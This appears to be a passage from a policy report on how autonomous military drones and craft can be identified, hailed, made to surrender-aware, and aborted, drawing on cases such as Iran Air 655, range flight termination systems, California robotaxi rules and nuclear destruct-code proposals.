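| Short-range beacon | An attack boat uses a fishing boat's number and kills sailors | Perfidy |
| Identity held by a neutral body | An attacker replays another country's broadcast to frame it | Breach of the scheme, but perfidy only if the broadcast implies protected status |
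| Beacon in shared zones | An attack boat poses as a neutral coastguard vessel | Perfidy if it kills, injures or captures; perhaps misuse of a neutral emblem |
| Sealed log | A state gives investigators a false record | Breach of the treaty, but not perfidy, because it comes after the attack |

The position on coded replies follows the *HPCR Manual* on air and missile warfare (2009), which was written by a group of legal experts and lists false military codes among lawful ruses, except for distress signals and codes reserved for protected craft. The rules at sea are looser in one respect, since by long custom a warship may fly a false flag while it approaches an enemy, as long as it shows its true one before attacking. An explosive boat could comply by switching to its real identity before its final run, but that would warn the target.

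Switching off a beacon is not perfidy, because it doesn't involve claiming any protection. Hiding that a machine is autonomous isn't perfidy either, because the law gives no special protection to piloted craft. A state that wants to avoid blame therefore has a legal reason, as well as a military one, to prefer a silent drone to one that broadcasts a false name. Broadcasting a false name can also leave evidence, because many large ships record the AIS messages they receive alongside their radar picture.

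## Duties to answer a call or heed a signal

A beacon only transmits. Anyone who wants to question an unknown craft or turn it away has to call it, usually without knowing who operates it or which channel the operator monitors. Aviation and shipping address this with *guard frequencies*, channels that all craft should monitor for distress calls and warnings.

### How a hail works

Civil aircraft use 121.5 megahertz, military aircraft use 243 megahertz, and ships use marine VHF channel 16, at 156.8 megahertz. All three carry ordinary speech, and everyone in range hears every call, so the caller has to describe a craft well enough for its crew to realise that the call is for them.

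Most large ships can also use *digital selective calling*, which sends a short message to one ship's nine-digit identity number and sets off an alarm on its bridge. The caller can make clear which ship is meant, but needs its number. Callers normally get the number from AIS, an identity broadcast that an attacking boat keeps switched off.

The radio horizon limits the range of a radio call. A merchant ship with an antenna 20 metres above the water can reach a sea drone with a one-metre antenna about 22 kilometres away. At 20 metres a second, the drone would need almost 19 minutes to cover that distance. But a lookout may not notice a small, low boat until it is much closer. If the crew first see it at four kilometres, they have 200 seconds to call, wait for an answer and turn.

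If an aircraft doesn't answer the radio, a fighter pilot can signal to it visually. The fighter flies slightly above and ahead of the other aircraft, normally to its left, rocks its wings and flashes its navigation lights at irregular intervals. This means "You have been intercepted, follow me." The other pilot rocks the wings in reply and follows the fighter through a slow turn. If the fighter makes an abrupt climbing turn away, the aircraft may proceed. A pilot who can't comply switches all available lights on and off at regular intervals, and a pilot in distress flashes them irregularly.

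A civil pilot must interpret and respond to interception signals, under rules reproduced by ICAO (2023), the United Nations agency for civil aviation. Forces on the ground can also signal a pilot to leave a prohibited or dangerous area by firing projectiles, ten seconds apart, that burst into red and green lights.

### Iran Air 655

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air flight 655, a scheduled Airbus service to Dubai with 290 people aboard, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The cruiser's crew picked up a brief military transponder signal and mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Unlawful Interference Airbus A300B2-203 EP-IBU, Sunday 3 July 1988*. Seven minutes after take-off, the *Vincennes* destroyed the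 airliner with two missiles, killing everyone on board.

The first call to the airliner went out about five minutes before the missiles hit. ICAO's investigators counted 11 calls, seven on 243 megahertz and four on 121.5. The *Vincennes* made ten of them, and another American warship, the frigate *Sides*, made the last. (The American investigation's own summary counts five calls on 243 megahertz and four on 121.5.)

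The airliner's crew could not have heard the calls on 243 megahertz because the Airbus had no receiver for that frequency (UPI 1988, reporting ICAO's findings). The *Vincennes* addressed those calls to "Iranian aircraft", "Iranian fighter" or "Iranian F-14", so they would have been misleading even to a crew that could hear them.

The four calls on 121.5 MHz were addressed to an "unidentified aircraft". Iran Air had told its pilots to monitor that channel at all times over the Gulf. ICAO concluded that the crew either weren't yet listening to it or didn't realise the calls were meant for them. Both explanations are plausible. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes case study*, the captain was busy with the climb and was probably listening to air traffic control at Bandar Abbas and Tehran. He also had little reason to think his flight was unidentified, since his transponder was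 sending its assigned civilian code.

The wording of the radio challenges made it harder for a pilot to recognise that they were meant for him. Iran's *Case Concerning the Aerial Incident of 3 July 1988* (1990), its pleading to the International Court of Justice, takes several examples from ICAO's report. The callers gave the aircraft's speed over the ground, which can differ from the airspeed on a pilot's instruments. They also gave geographical coordinates, which a pilot can't quickly convert into a place, and a bearing and range from a ship the pilot could not see. The American investigation also found such challenges ambiguous, because they did not make clear which aircraft the ship meant.

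Only the last call, from the *Sides*, was specific enough. Iran says it came 39 seconds before impact and that the airliner's crew were talking to Bandar Abbas for 11 of those seconds. The Naval Institute says it came 40 seconds before the launch, which would be about a minute before impact. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988) supports the Naval Institute's time better, because it places the airliner 15.5 nautical miles from the cruiser when the *Sides* called. At 383 knots, the airliner needed about 70 seconds to reach the point eight miles from the cruiser where the missiles hit it. Either way, the crew had very little time to understand the call and answer.

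The British warship HMS *Beaver* heard the American calls on 121.5 MHz, which is fairly strong evidence that they were sent. Iran denied that the Americans had sent them in a form anyone could hear, since several ground stations and two of three neighbouring warships reported nothing.

The captain of the *Sides*, David Carlson, also tried another warning. He ordered his crew to point their missile-guidance radar at the aircraft, because Iranian military pilots usually turned for home when they detected that radar. Airliners don't carry equipment to detect it, and flight 655 kept climbing. Carlson decided the aircraft was no threat. His crew recognised its civilian transponder code at almost the moment the *Vincennes* fired.

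### How much the silence proved

The chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff listed the unanswered warnings among six problems that the captain of the *Vincennes* could not discount. But seven of the eleven warnings were on 243 megahertz, a channel that an airliner was certain not to answer, so silence there did not help to tell an airliner from a fighter.

If an airliner's crew had a one-in-five chance of answering each of the other four calls, and those chances were independent, it would have a 41 percent chance (0.8⁴) of missing all four. Assuming a hostile pilot would never answer, the silence should have cut the odds that the aircraft was an airliner by a factor of about 2.4. Someone who wrongly counted all 11 calls would have cut them by a factor of nearly 12. Even 2.4 is probably too high, because a crew with no radio tuned to 121.5 MHz would miss every call for the same reason.

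The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Assails World Body's Ruling on Airbus Downing* reported ICAO's finding that the *Vincennes* also had no way to hear flight 655's crew talk to air traffic control. The crew answered calls throughout the flight, but on channels the cruiser could not receive.

### What ICAO asked for afterwards

In March 1989 ICAO's governing council endorsed its technical commission's conclusions on the inquiry's safety recommendations. The council urged states to coordinate civil and military activity and to identify civil aircraft properly, according to ICAO's *Observations of the International Civil Aviation Organization* (1992). The commission's review also led to ICAO's *Manual Concerning Safety Measures Relating to Military Activities* (1990), which is non-binding guidance.

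Under the manual, a military unit should preferably warn an airliner through air traffic control, which can reach the pilot on a channel the pilot is already using, rather than hail the aircraft directly. In an emergency the unit may call on 121.5 MHz, but it should give the aircraft's call sign, its transponder code, or a position that means something to a pilot, such as the distance and direction from an airport. The manual also suggests that military units get flight schedules in advance and listen to civil control channels. The *Vincennes* had a copy of the published timetable that listed the Iranian airliner's flight.

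Airline pilots have a further reason not to answer. In *Communication Interference by Military Warships in the Pacific Region* (2023), the international pilots' federation, IFALPA, told crews not to respond to calls from warships and to report them to air traffic control. This is sensible, because a pilot who changes course at a stranger's request may fly into the path of another aircraft. But a warship's crew calling such an airliner would again get no reply. ICAO says it is updating the 1990 manual.

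### Calling a craft with no crew

The crew of flight 655 were trained and had working radios. An uncrewed craft's radio can still receive a call, but something else has to work out whom the call is for, what it means and what to do about it.

An autonomous craft can record what it hears on channel 16 and send the audio to a remote operator, who answers through the craft's own transmitter. A link through a satellite in high orbit adds about half a second to each exchange, which hardly matters in a conversation. The number of operators matters more. If 50 boats are each hailed once an hour for two minutes, the calls add up to 100 minutes of talk per hour, so the job needs at least two people. Robotaxi companies already keep staff on call for police and fire crews.

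A relay fails when the control link fails, and it can break radio silence twice, once when the drone forwards the call and again when it answers. A force could avoid the first transmission by having another ship or aircraft listen to the guard channels in the same area. The operator could then order the drone to change course without the drone transmitting, and the caller would get no answer but would see it turn.

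**Automatic reply.** Software can answer a call without a link to a remote operator. To reply by voice, it must understand accented speech over a noisy radio and work out whether "the vessel on my starboard bow" refers to its own craft. A data message avoids both problems. ABS's *Brief* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO) accepted a newer system for two-way data exchange over VHF as an alternative to AIS. A ship could use it to send a standard query, and an uncrewed boat could return a standard answer, such as "no crew, holding this course, keep 500 metres clear."

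An automatic reply may be enough for a merchant crew trying to avoid a collision, but it is less useful to anyone who needs the craft to do something its designer did not foresee. It can also mislead callers, who may take "message received" to mean that a person has received the message.

**Registry lookup.** The caller can look for the operator and ignore the craft. Shoufan and Alkadi (2021), in *Integrating Counter-UAS Systems into the UTM System for Reliable Decision Making*, designed a procedure for civilian drones that send no identity. It starts when a counter-drone system, for example at an airport, detects such a drone:

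1. The system searches a database of authorised flights for anyone with permission to fly in that place at that time.
2. If it finds nobody, it may stop the drone at once, depending on local policy.
3. If it finds a likely operator, it passes the name to the aviation authority, which asks that person to check the drone's identity signal.
4. If the operator restores the signal, the system checks that it can now receive it.
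5. If the operator can't restore it, or insists that it is already working, the authority assesses the risk. It then either lets the flight continue or sets a deadline for stopping it.
6. If the operator says "I am not flying" or doesn't reply, the authority approves an immediate attempt to bring the drone down.

In a simulation with 250 drones at once, three-quarters of these cases took less than seven seconds and the slowest took 7.5. A drone flying at 20 metres a second covers 150 metres in 7.5 seconds. But the simulation ran on one computer, with a script in place of human operators. A real operator has to notice the message, read it and look at the drone, which could easily take a minute.

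The last step treats an unanswered message as grounds for attack, as the reasoning aboard the *Vincennes* did. In peacetime this usually results in a broken drone. A wartime version would also need a database of military flights. That database would be extremely valuable to an enemy, so no force would let neutral ships search it.

Governments can also ask each other about drones, as Romania asked Ukraine about those drifting near Romania's offshore gas project. A standing contact point in each navy could take such questions without revealing any list of the navy's drones. Its staff would need to know where those drones were and be willing to confirm that a drone was theirs.

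### The code for autonomous ships

The IMO adopted the first international safety code for autonomous ships in May 2026. It is voluntary and took effect on 1 July (US Coast Guard, *Adoption of the International Code*, 2026). The code covers remotely operated and autonomous ships, even those with some crew aboard, according to the NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, which analyses a late draft.

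Ships operating with little or no crew must still comply with the SOLAS convention. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* adds that they must be as safe as a conventional ship. SOLAS requires ships to keep a radio watch for distress calls and, where practicable, to listen on channel 16 at the place from which the crew normally navigate. For a remotely operated ship, that place may be a control room ashore. SOLAS also requires a master who learns of people in distress at sea to go and help them, unless the ship is unable to do so or it would be unreasonable.

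According to PortCalls' *IMO adopts safety code for autonomous ships as AI tech advances* (2026), the master keeps overall responsibility for an autonomous ship even when not aboard, so a distress call should always have a human recipient. The master's options for responding are less clear, because a cargo ship with no crew has nobody to lower a boat or pull an injured person from the water. The ship could still relay the call, stand by and give the rescuers a position.

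The IMO's safety code for autonomous ships applies only to cargo ships, so it places no duty on a naval drone. The IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032, according to Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026). In the meantime, member states plan a trial period to gather experience.

Slayton notes that an uncrewed military boat reportedly picked up the F-16 pilot near Hormuz in December 2026, so such boats can apparently carry out rescues. The pilot belonged to the force that was looking for him, but a merchant sailor in the same water would have needed the boat's operators to hear a call on a civilian channel and decide to divert.

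### An incidents agreement for autonomous craft

Navies have previously agreed on rules for close encounters. In the 1960s American and Soviet warships shadowed each other closely, and some collided. In May 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which requires ships to stay well clear of each other, to avoid manoeuvring through the other side's formations, and to use agreed signals when operating close together. Crews may not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. Each side must normally give three to five days' notice of dangerous activity on the high seas, and the navies meet every year to discuss complaints.

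Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a successor in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Their international autonomous incidents agreement would set rules for how military autonomous systems behave, particularly at sea and in the air. It aims to reduce the risk that a machine's unexpected behaviour starts a fight, and to reduce doubt about whether a human intended what the machine did.

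An agreement between navies could set a minimum distance from crewed ships, require a standard reply to a hail, and forbid uncrewed boats from heading straight at a ship and then veering off. It could also give each navy a telephone number to call to ask whether an approach was deliberate.

The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones, in *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (1985), argued that the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement worked largely because both navies wanted to avoid accidents and dealt with each other directly, away from publicity. The rules were also easy to check. A captain could see when a gun was pointed at his ship, photograph it and bring the picture to the next meeting. The agreement did not prevent deliberate confrontation. In February 1988, Soviet ships intentionally bumped two American warships in Black Sea waters that the Soviet Union claimed.

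The 1972 rules would have to be changed to cover drones, because they define a warship as having a crew under naval discipline and an aircraft as a *manned* military craft. A larger difficulty is that they left much to the judgement of officers, who could tell a clumsy manoeuvre from a threatening one, whereas software needs numerical limits. If a rule requires an uncrewed boat to turn away at 500 metres, an opponent can use crewed boats to herd it wherever it likes, just as some drivers cut in front of cars that show a self-driving lamp. American negotiators opposed fixed distances in 1972, partly because such limits would have restricted surveillance.

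A large autonomous fleet also has an advantage, because a navy can install a rule on every boat in one update, whereas it has to train thousands of officers to obey the same rule, and some will ignore it. If one boat then breaks the rule, the other side can ask for an explanation, and the navy can't blame a reckless captain.

The 1972 agreement was between two navies that were not at war with each other, and its prohibitions on aiming weapons would make no sense between enemies in wartime. A successor would be most useful between a warring state and neutral states. Russia and Ukraine could each agree with Turkey, Romania and Bulgaria on how naval drones should behave near neutral ships, without promising each other anything. This would help prevent accidents, but it would not stop a government that wants to sink a neutral ship and deny it.

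### Surrendering to a machine

Some signals oblige a force to hold its fire. Under Additional Protocol I, nobody may attack a person who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, as long as they commit no hostile act and don't try to escape. The rule doesn't specify a signal, so a soldier might drop a rifle, raise both hands, wave a white cloth or walk slowly forward.

People have already surrendered to drones. Near Bakhmut in May 2023, a Russian soldier alone in a trench gestured to the Ukrainian drone above him that he wanted to give up. Its crew dropped a note with instructions to follow the drone, and he walked behind it to the Ukrainian lines. Ukraine had already published instructions for Russian soldiers to surrender this way. In July 2025, Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade announced that it had taken prisoners in the Kharkiv region using only drones and ground robots. By its account,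 one robot had blown up at the Russian position and a second was approaching when the soldiers held up a piece of cardboard on which they had written that they wanted to surrender. Drones then guided them into captivity.

In both cases the machine was remotely piloted, and a person interpreted the gesture or read the cardboard. These cases show that a camera and a radio link can be enough for a surrender, but not that software could accept one.

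The philosopher Robert Sparrow examines that problem in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015). Surrender is hard for a machine to recognise because it depends on what a person intends. A soldier with raised arms may be surrendering, climbing out of a trench or signalling to a comrade. Sparrow does not conclude that every weapon must be able to recognise surrender, because a target has little opportunity to surrender to a weapon that hits soon after launch, just as with an artillery shell. The objection to a weapon that lacks this ability grows with the time between launch and impact and with the weapon's freedom to choose targets.

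On this argument, a loitering munition that searches an area for two hours raises a serious problem, because soldiers who were fighting when it took off may have given up long before it finds them. The problem is modest for a drone that locks onto a vehicle one kilometre away and strikes 50 seconds later. The quadcopters that reportedly flew near Chasiv Yar in "Terminator mode" were closer to the loitering munition.

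One way to keep autonomous weapons from killing soldiers who are surrendering is to use them only where surrender is very unlikely, for example against missiles in flight. Another is to agree on a surrender signal that machines can read easily, such as a coded light or a radio message. But a surrendering soldier who has lost the signaling device, or never had one, has the same right not to be killed, and the attacking army can't make its enemy responsible for carrying the right equipment.

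### Medical signals and the digital emblem

Medical transports already have signals that a machine could read. Annex I of Additional Protocol I provides for three besides the painted red cross or red crescent:

- **Light.** A medical aircraft may show a blue light that flashes 60 to 100 times a minute. An ordinary camera taking 30 pictures a second records at least 18 of them per flash, so timing the flashes is easy if the light is in view.
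- **Radio.** The crew send the international urgency signal, "pan-pan", three times, followed by a word that marks the transport as medical. They then give its call sign, position, type, route and expected times.
- **Radar code.** The parties to a conflict can reserve a transponder code for a medical aircraft.

The annex also describes an underwater sound signal that lets a submarine recognise a hospital ship. All of these signals are optional, and a medical unit keeps its protection without them. Software that spared only craft that signalled would therefore be unlawful. A gun crew makes the same mistake when it treats a missing friend-or-foe reply as proof of an enemy.

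The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is working on a *digital emblem*, which would mark a hospital's computers as legally protected from cyberattack. *ADEM* (Linker and Basin, 2023) proposes a design in which the hospital publishes a signed statement that its systems are protected, and a government or the ICRC vouches for the signing key. Anyone can check the signature, and attackers can do so without revealing that they are preparing an attack, which matters because soldiers will not look for an emblem if looking gives them away.

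The same idea could work for an ambulance. A small transmitter could send out a signed emblem, and a passing weapon could receive and check it without transmitting. But as with other beacons, the signal would reveal the ambulance's position, and an enemy could replay it elsewhere.

In October 2024 an international conference of states and Red Cross organisations encouraged the ICRC to continue its work on a digital emblem. In 2025 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, formed a working group on digital emblems. The group must agree on requirements and an overall design before settling on a protocol. Separately, states would have to amend Annex I or adopt a new treaty to give the digital emblem the same legal standing as the painted one.

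No signal helps against an attacker who sees it and attacks anyway. *What Can We Do About Drone Attacks on Civilians?* (Greenwood, 2026) documents a drone strike on a Ukrainian Red Cross vehicle in June 2026 and a Russian attack on World Food Programme vehicles in October 2025. The footage of the second attack came from a first-person-view drone, so a pilot could have watched the vehicles throughout the drone's approach.

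### Signals that may be false

Soldiers have pretended to surrender, and armies have moved ammunition in ambulances. If every weapon in a fleet broke off its attack on seeing a white flag, the enemy could put one on every tank. Cryptography can prevent some forgery of electronic emblems, but it can't show that a vehicle with a genuine emblem carries patients, and it can't authenticate a surrender made by raising hands.

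Still, a fake surrender is much less dangerous to a robot than to a person. A hidden grenade may kill a soldier who walks forward to take a prisoner, but if a drone waits and watches instead, only the machine is at risk. A force that uses drones can therefore treat more signals as genuine than one that sends infantry.

Let p be the probability that a signal is genuine, H the harm of killing someone who is surrendering, and C the cost of sparing someone who is not. Holding fire is better when pH is greater than (1 − p)C, which simplifies to

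p > C / (C + H)

If killing a surrendering soldier is ten times as bad as letting a fighting one escape, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9 percent. The weapon should then hold fire even if nine out of every ten such signals are fake. (The law doesn't allow this kind of weighing once a surrender is clear, so the calculation applies only to doubtful cases.)

The threshold also depends on how much would be lost by waiting. If a drone can circle for several minutes while its operator looks more closely, C might be a tenth as large, and the threshold falls to about 1 percent. With 30 seconds of battery left, the drone has to strike or crash, so its operator has the strongest reason to decide that the signal is fake and the least time to check.

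## Abort channels outside the normal control link

A white flag or a call on channel 16 can save people only if someone can then stop the platform. The operator would normally send the stop order over the control link, but jamming often breaks that link. An out-of-band abort channel carries the order over a separate link. Rocket ranges have relied on such channels for decades.

### Flight termination on test ranges

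A rocket that veers off course can reach a town within minutes, so ranges require many rockets and test missiles to carry a *flight termination system*, which irreversibly ends the flight on command. Depending on the vehicle, the system breaks open the motor or fuel tank with explosives, shuts down the engine, or moves an aircraft's control surfaces so that the aircraft can't glide.

The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), which sets common rules for American test ranges, requires a flight termination system to work even if another system on the vehicle fails. It therefore has its own receivers and power supply. No single fault may disable it, so most parts are duplicated, and each set has its own battery. *Reliability Considerations for Launch Vehicle Command Destruct Systems*, a NASA guide, lists two antennas, two receiver-decoders and a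 range safety battery for each solid rocket booster. When the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, its two boosters flew on, and a range safety officer destroyed them by remote control.

The stop order has two stages, "arm" and "terminate". In one type of receiver, each stage uses a different pair of radio tones. The receiver ignores "terminate" unless "arm" has come first, so stray interference is unlikely to destroy a good rocket. The published standard gives the tone combinations, so they would not keep out an enemy. Newer receivers accept encrypted digital messages.

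Range safety staff operate the abort system's consoles and hold any physical keys. The team flying the vehicle wants the flight to succeed, and it may not activate the system without the safety staff's approval. Ranges still use these systems. In November 2023 the US Air Force ended the test flight of a Minuteman III intercontinental missile because of what SpaceWar describes as an unanticipated event.

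The standard requires a reliability of at least 0.999 with 95 percent confidence. To demonstrate that by testing alone, engineers would need n successes in a row, where

0.999ⁿ = 0.05

Demonstrating a reliability of 0.999 with 95% confidence would take n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, or about 2,995 tests without a failure. That many tests would cost too much, so the standard accepts compliance with its rules on design, component testing and pre-flight checks. The reliability figure is therefore a prediction based on good engineering practice, and it applies to a range where nobody is trying to block the signal.

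The standard requires a signal at least 12 decibels (about 16 times) above the minimum the receiver needs. That margin is comfortable against ordinary fading but poor against jamming. A jammer one kilometre from a drone can match the signal from an abort transmitter 50 kilometres away with 1/2,500 of the transmitter's power.

Other features of the design would suit a weapon better. On uncrewed aircraft with an autopilot, the ordinary control link must not be able to override the independent termination channel. The termination receiver also sends its output directly to the arming devices. On a weapon with both features, mission software that scored better when aborts failed could not block an abort order that had reached the receiver.

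Some rockets carry an autonomous flight termination system, which compares the rocket's position with limits set before launch and ends the flight, without needing an order, if the rocket crosses them. The standard requires at least two independent tracking sources, with no gap longer than three seconds. A drone could be programmed with a similar boundary around a city, but in wartime it may lose satellite navigation for much longer than three seconds.

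### Weapons that operators can redirect in flight

A few weapons already accept new orders after launch. Operators of the Block IV Tomahawk cruise missile can use its two-way satellite link to send it to another target or have it circle. The operator of a Switchblade, a small American loitering munition, can call off its dive in the last seconds and try again later.

Abort orders usually travel over the same link as the video and targeting commands, so they are not out-of-band. A cruise missile that loses the link would normally continue to the last target it received. Speed also makes recall difficult. A Tomahawk covers about 240 metres a second, so it would travel more than seven kilometres during a recall that took 30 seconds to approve and send.

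The Storm Shadow, a European cruise missile, can abort without receiving a message. If its camera can't match the target to a stored image, the missile can fly to a crash point that planners chose beforehand. This protects people near a target the missile can't find, but not people who have just walked into a building that still matches the stored image.

### Weapons that become harmless by themselves

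The 1907 Hague convention on submarine mines requires some weapons to become harmless without an order. Unanchored contact mines must become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. Anchored contact mines must do so as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes when they miss.

The naval drone that reached Constanța in June 2026 exploded about four hours after Romania's defence ministry learned of it. If its fuse had deactivated an hour after Ukraine lost control, the port would have faced a drifting hull full of explosives, which divers would still have had to deal with, but much less urgently. The convention was written long before sea drones existed, and lawyers could argue over whether one is a mine, a torpedo or neither.

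Under Amended Protocol II (1996), part of a United Nations treaty on conventional weapons, no more than 10 percent of activated anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also *self-deactivate* as a backup, typically because its fuse depends on a battery that runs down. With both features, no more than one in 1,000 activated mines may still work after 120 days.

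For 10,000 scattered mines, the limits allow up to 1,000 intact mines after 30 days and ten working ones after 120. If the two mechanisms fail independently, they allow the backup to fail in at most 1 percent of cases, because 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. A flat battery is a good backup because it needs no working computer and no radio link that an enemy could jam.

The same approach would work for drones, and the Geneva draft on autonomous weapons also mentions self-deactivation. A munition that can circle for two hours could carry a fuse that goes dead after two and a half. This would protect a fisherman who finds it in a cave weeks later, but not a soldier who surrenders after one hour, when the weapon is still live.

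### Stop when told, or stop unless told to continue

A weapon that follows the rule *stop when told* continues until it receives a valid abort. One that follows *stop unless told to continue* needs regular permission and stops if none arrives. Jamming that blocks these signals therefore prevents the first weapon from being aborted but causes the second to stop.

Suppose an operator sends a message every ten seconds, and each one gets through the jamming with probability r. The chance that none of the six messages sent in a minute arrives is (1 − r)⁶. Under the first rule, that is the chance that an abort fails to arrive within a minute. Under the second, suppose the weapon stops after any minute in which it received no permission. Over an hour's flight, the chance that it stops by mistake is

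1 − [1 − (1 − r)⁶]⁶⁰

| Messages that arrive | Stop when told: abort doesn't arrive within a minute | Stop unless told to continue: weapon stops by mistake within an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.0001% | 0.006% |
| 70% | 0.07% | 4% |
| 50% | 1.6% | 61% |
| 20% | 26% | Almost 100% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% |

If half the messages arrive, an abort almost always reaches the weapon, but under the permission rule an attacker would lose most of its weapons to false stops. Jamming comes in bursts, so the real figures would be less clear-cut.

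An autonomous weapon can be designed to stop when it receives an abort command, or to stop whenever it no longer receives permission to continue. If all signals are blocked, only the weapon that needs permission will stop, which makes that design safer for bystanders. It also has a serious military disadvantage, because an enemy can stop the weapon just by jamming its signals. To stop a weapon that relies on an abort command, an enemy would have to steal or forge a code.

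Test ranges sometimes accept the permission rule. The Range Commanders Council allows a receiver that ends the flight if a monitoring signal is lost for longer than a set time. To prevent one faulty receiver from destroying a good vehicle, engineers can connect two so that they end the flight only if both lose the signal. If each receiver fails independently on 1 percent of flights, both will fail together on about one flight in 10,000. A jammer can still end the flight because it blocks the signal to both receivers at once.

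Permission to attack can also be limited in time. During the Cold War, American nuclear bombers flew to a set point and turned back unless they received a coded order to go on. A drone could similarly request permission five kilometres from its target, before it enters the jammed area. At 20 metres a second, it would need 250 seconds to reach the target, so the permission would have to last at least that long. Operators could not be sure of withdrawing it during those four minutes, but this is much better than relying on approval given before take-off.

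As with lost-link behaviour, the choice between the rules should depend on the target. The case for requiring fresh permission is much stronger for a munition that searches for people or vehicles than for a missile aimed at a bridge.

### Driverless cars in California

Driverless cars already operate under rules that let outsiders stop them. A California law that took effect on 1 July 2026 (text reproduced by FindLaw) requires companies to staff an emergency telephone line and answer within 30 seconds. Each car must also have a two-way voice device that lets police and firefighters reach a person just as fast. That person must be able to immobilise the car, move it as an official directs, or let the official move it.

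Officials can also order a whole fleet of autonomous cars out of an area by sending an *emergency geofencing message*. On 28 April 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles announced regulations providing for this in a press release, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, which says that cars inside the area must leave and no others may enter.

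The regulation itself requires less. An earlier draft, which California DMV (2026) published with its changes marked, prohibited driverless cars from operating in the area until officials reopened it. According to the department's *Final Statement of Reasons*, commenters objected that this went beyond the statute, and the department agreed. The final version, *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, instead requires a manufacturer to "issue direction to its fleet" to leave or stay away from the area.

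The statute gives the company two minutes to send that direction but sets no deadline for the cars to leave. A car travelling at 30 miles an hour covers a mile in two minutes. An equivalent rule for weapons would have to specify whether the deadline applies to the order or to the weapon's response, since a drone could hit its target well within two minutes.

California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* also requires a company to monitor each driverless car's link through a redundant communications network and explain what the car will do if the link fails. The usual fallback is a *minimal risk condition*, which the regulations define as a stable, stopped condition, but an aircraft has no such condition while it is in the air.

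Stopping can also be the wrong response for a car. KFBK's *NHTSA Sends Warning To Robotaxi Companies* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the federal road safety regulator told robotaxi companies to keep their cars from blocking emergency workers and wanted changes by the end of the month. California will fine companies whose cars block emergency workers for more than 30 minutes, according to Moon's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (2026). Federal law might override the state's requirement for a voice device, according to lawyers writing for Inside Global Tech.

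Regulators can restrict a fleet without shutting it down. In November 2026 the Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo, a robotaxi company, to stop driving on freeways, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Waymo linked the stoppage to encounters in freeway construction zones.

Firefighters can get driverless cars cleared from a street without a secret code by asking the company, which sends the command over its own link. The company complies because refusing would put its permit at risk. A neutral ship's crew could ask a navy to call off a drone in the same way, but a navy has no permit that a regulator could suspend if it refused. That is the main argument for giving outsiders a key that works without the operator's help.

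### The argument over destroying nuclear missiles after launch

An enemy might steal such a key, a danger American planners considered when deciding whether to fit nuclear missiles with a device that could destroy them in flight. Missiles on test flights usually had one, but Strategic Air Command refused to add the device to its operational missiles because the Soviet Union might find a way to blow up all the missiles. Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* attributes this account to the journalist Eric Schlosser. It also quotes General Thomas Power, who once led the command, as warning that a recall device would let enemy agents "dud" the weapon.

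In *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (1990), the physicist Sherman Frankel argued that engineers could overcome this objection. He pointed to a 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to make every effort to render harmless or destroy a nuclear weapon launched by accident. He searched archives and asked officials but found no official American study of how to do so.

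In Frankel's plan, satellites or sensors at the silo would detect the launch, and the authority that could order launches would decide whether to abort. A satellite would then relay a destruct code to the missile. Frankel calculated that a 12-watt transmitter in high orbit would be enough.

The code would be a random 32-bit number stored in the missile, which gives about 4.3 billion possibilities. If the missile allowed only 100 attempts, an enemy would have about a 1 in 43 million chance of guessing the code. Intercepting an old code would not help an enemy guess the next one, because each would be a new random number.

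Theft of the codes is harder to rule out. Frankel proposed changing them regularly, storing them at separate sites, and splitting each one so a thief would need pieces from several centres. But he quotes McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, as saying that "the President would want to be told that there is no risk."

His answer was a second code, the *disable code*, that permanently switches off a missile's destruct receiver. Leaders would send it once they had made an irrevocable decision to attack, which would make a stolen destruct code useless. Only the top of the chain of command would hold the disable code, so a rogue crew could not use it to protect an unauthorised launch.

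This largely answers Power's objection for a deliberate attack, provided that the disable code reaches the missiles before the enemy uses the destruct code. But once the missiles are disabled from receiving the destruct code, leaders can no longer correct their own mistake. Frankel would therefore not send the disable code after a launch based only on a warning of attack, which would leave those missiles vulnerable to a stolen destruct code. He also conceded that a president who could abort missiles might be tempted to launch them as a bluff, though he doubted this was realistic.

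Retired submarine commanders told Frankel they feared that the device would make their weapons more complicated and less reliable. Others trusted safeguards that prevent a bad launch in the first place. The Arms Control Association published an argument that the US Air Force already studies how an unauthorised launch could happen and builds its software to make blocking a launch much easier than starting one. Those safeguards don't help if leaders order a launch based on false information.

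Frankel also saw that a successful abort might not calm the country under attack. Disarming the warhead by radio would be cheap and simple, but the other side's radar would still show the warhead approaching. He therefore wanted an explosion the other side could see. For cruise missiles, he suggested an order to disarm, turn towards an ocean or the North Pole, climb to where radar could see the missile, and transmit its change of course. A drone heading for a neutral port by mistake could follow a similar order.

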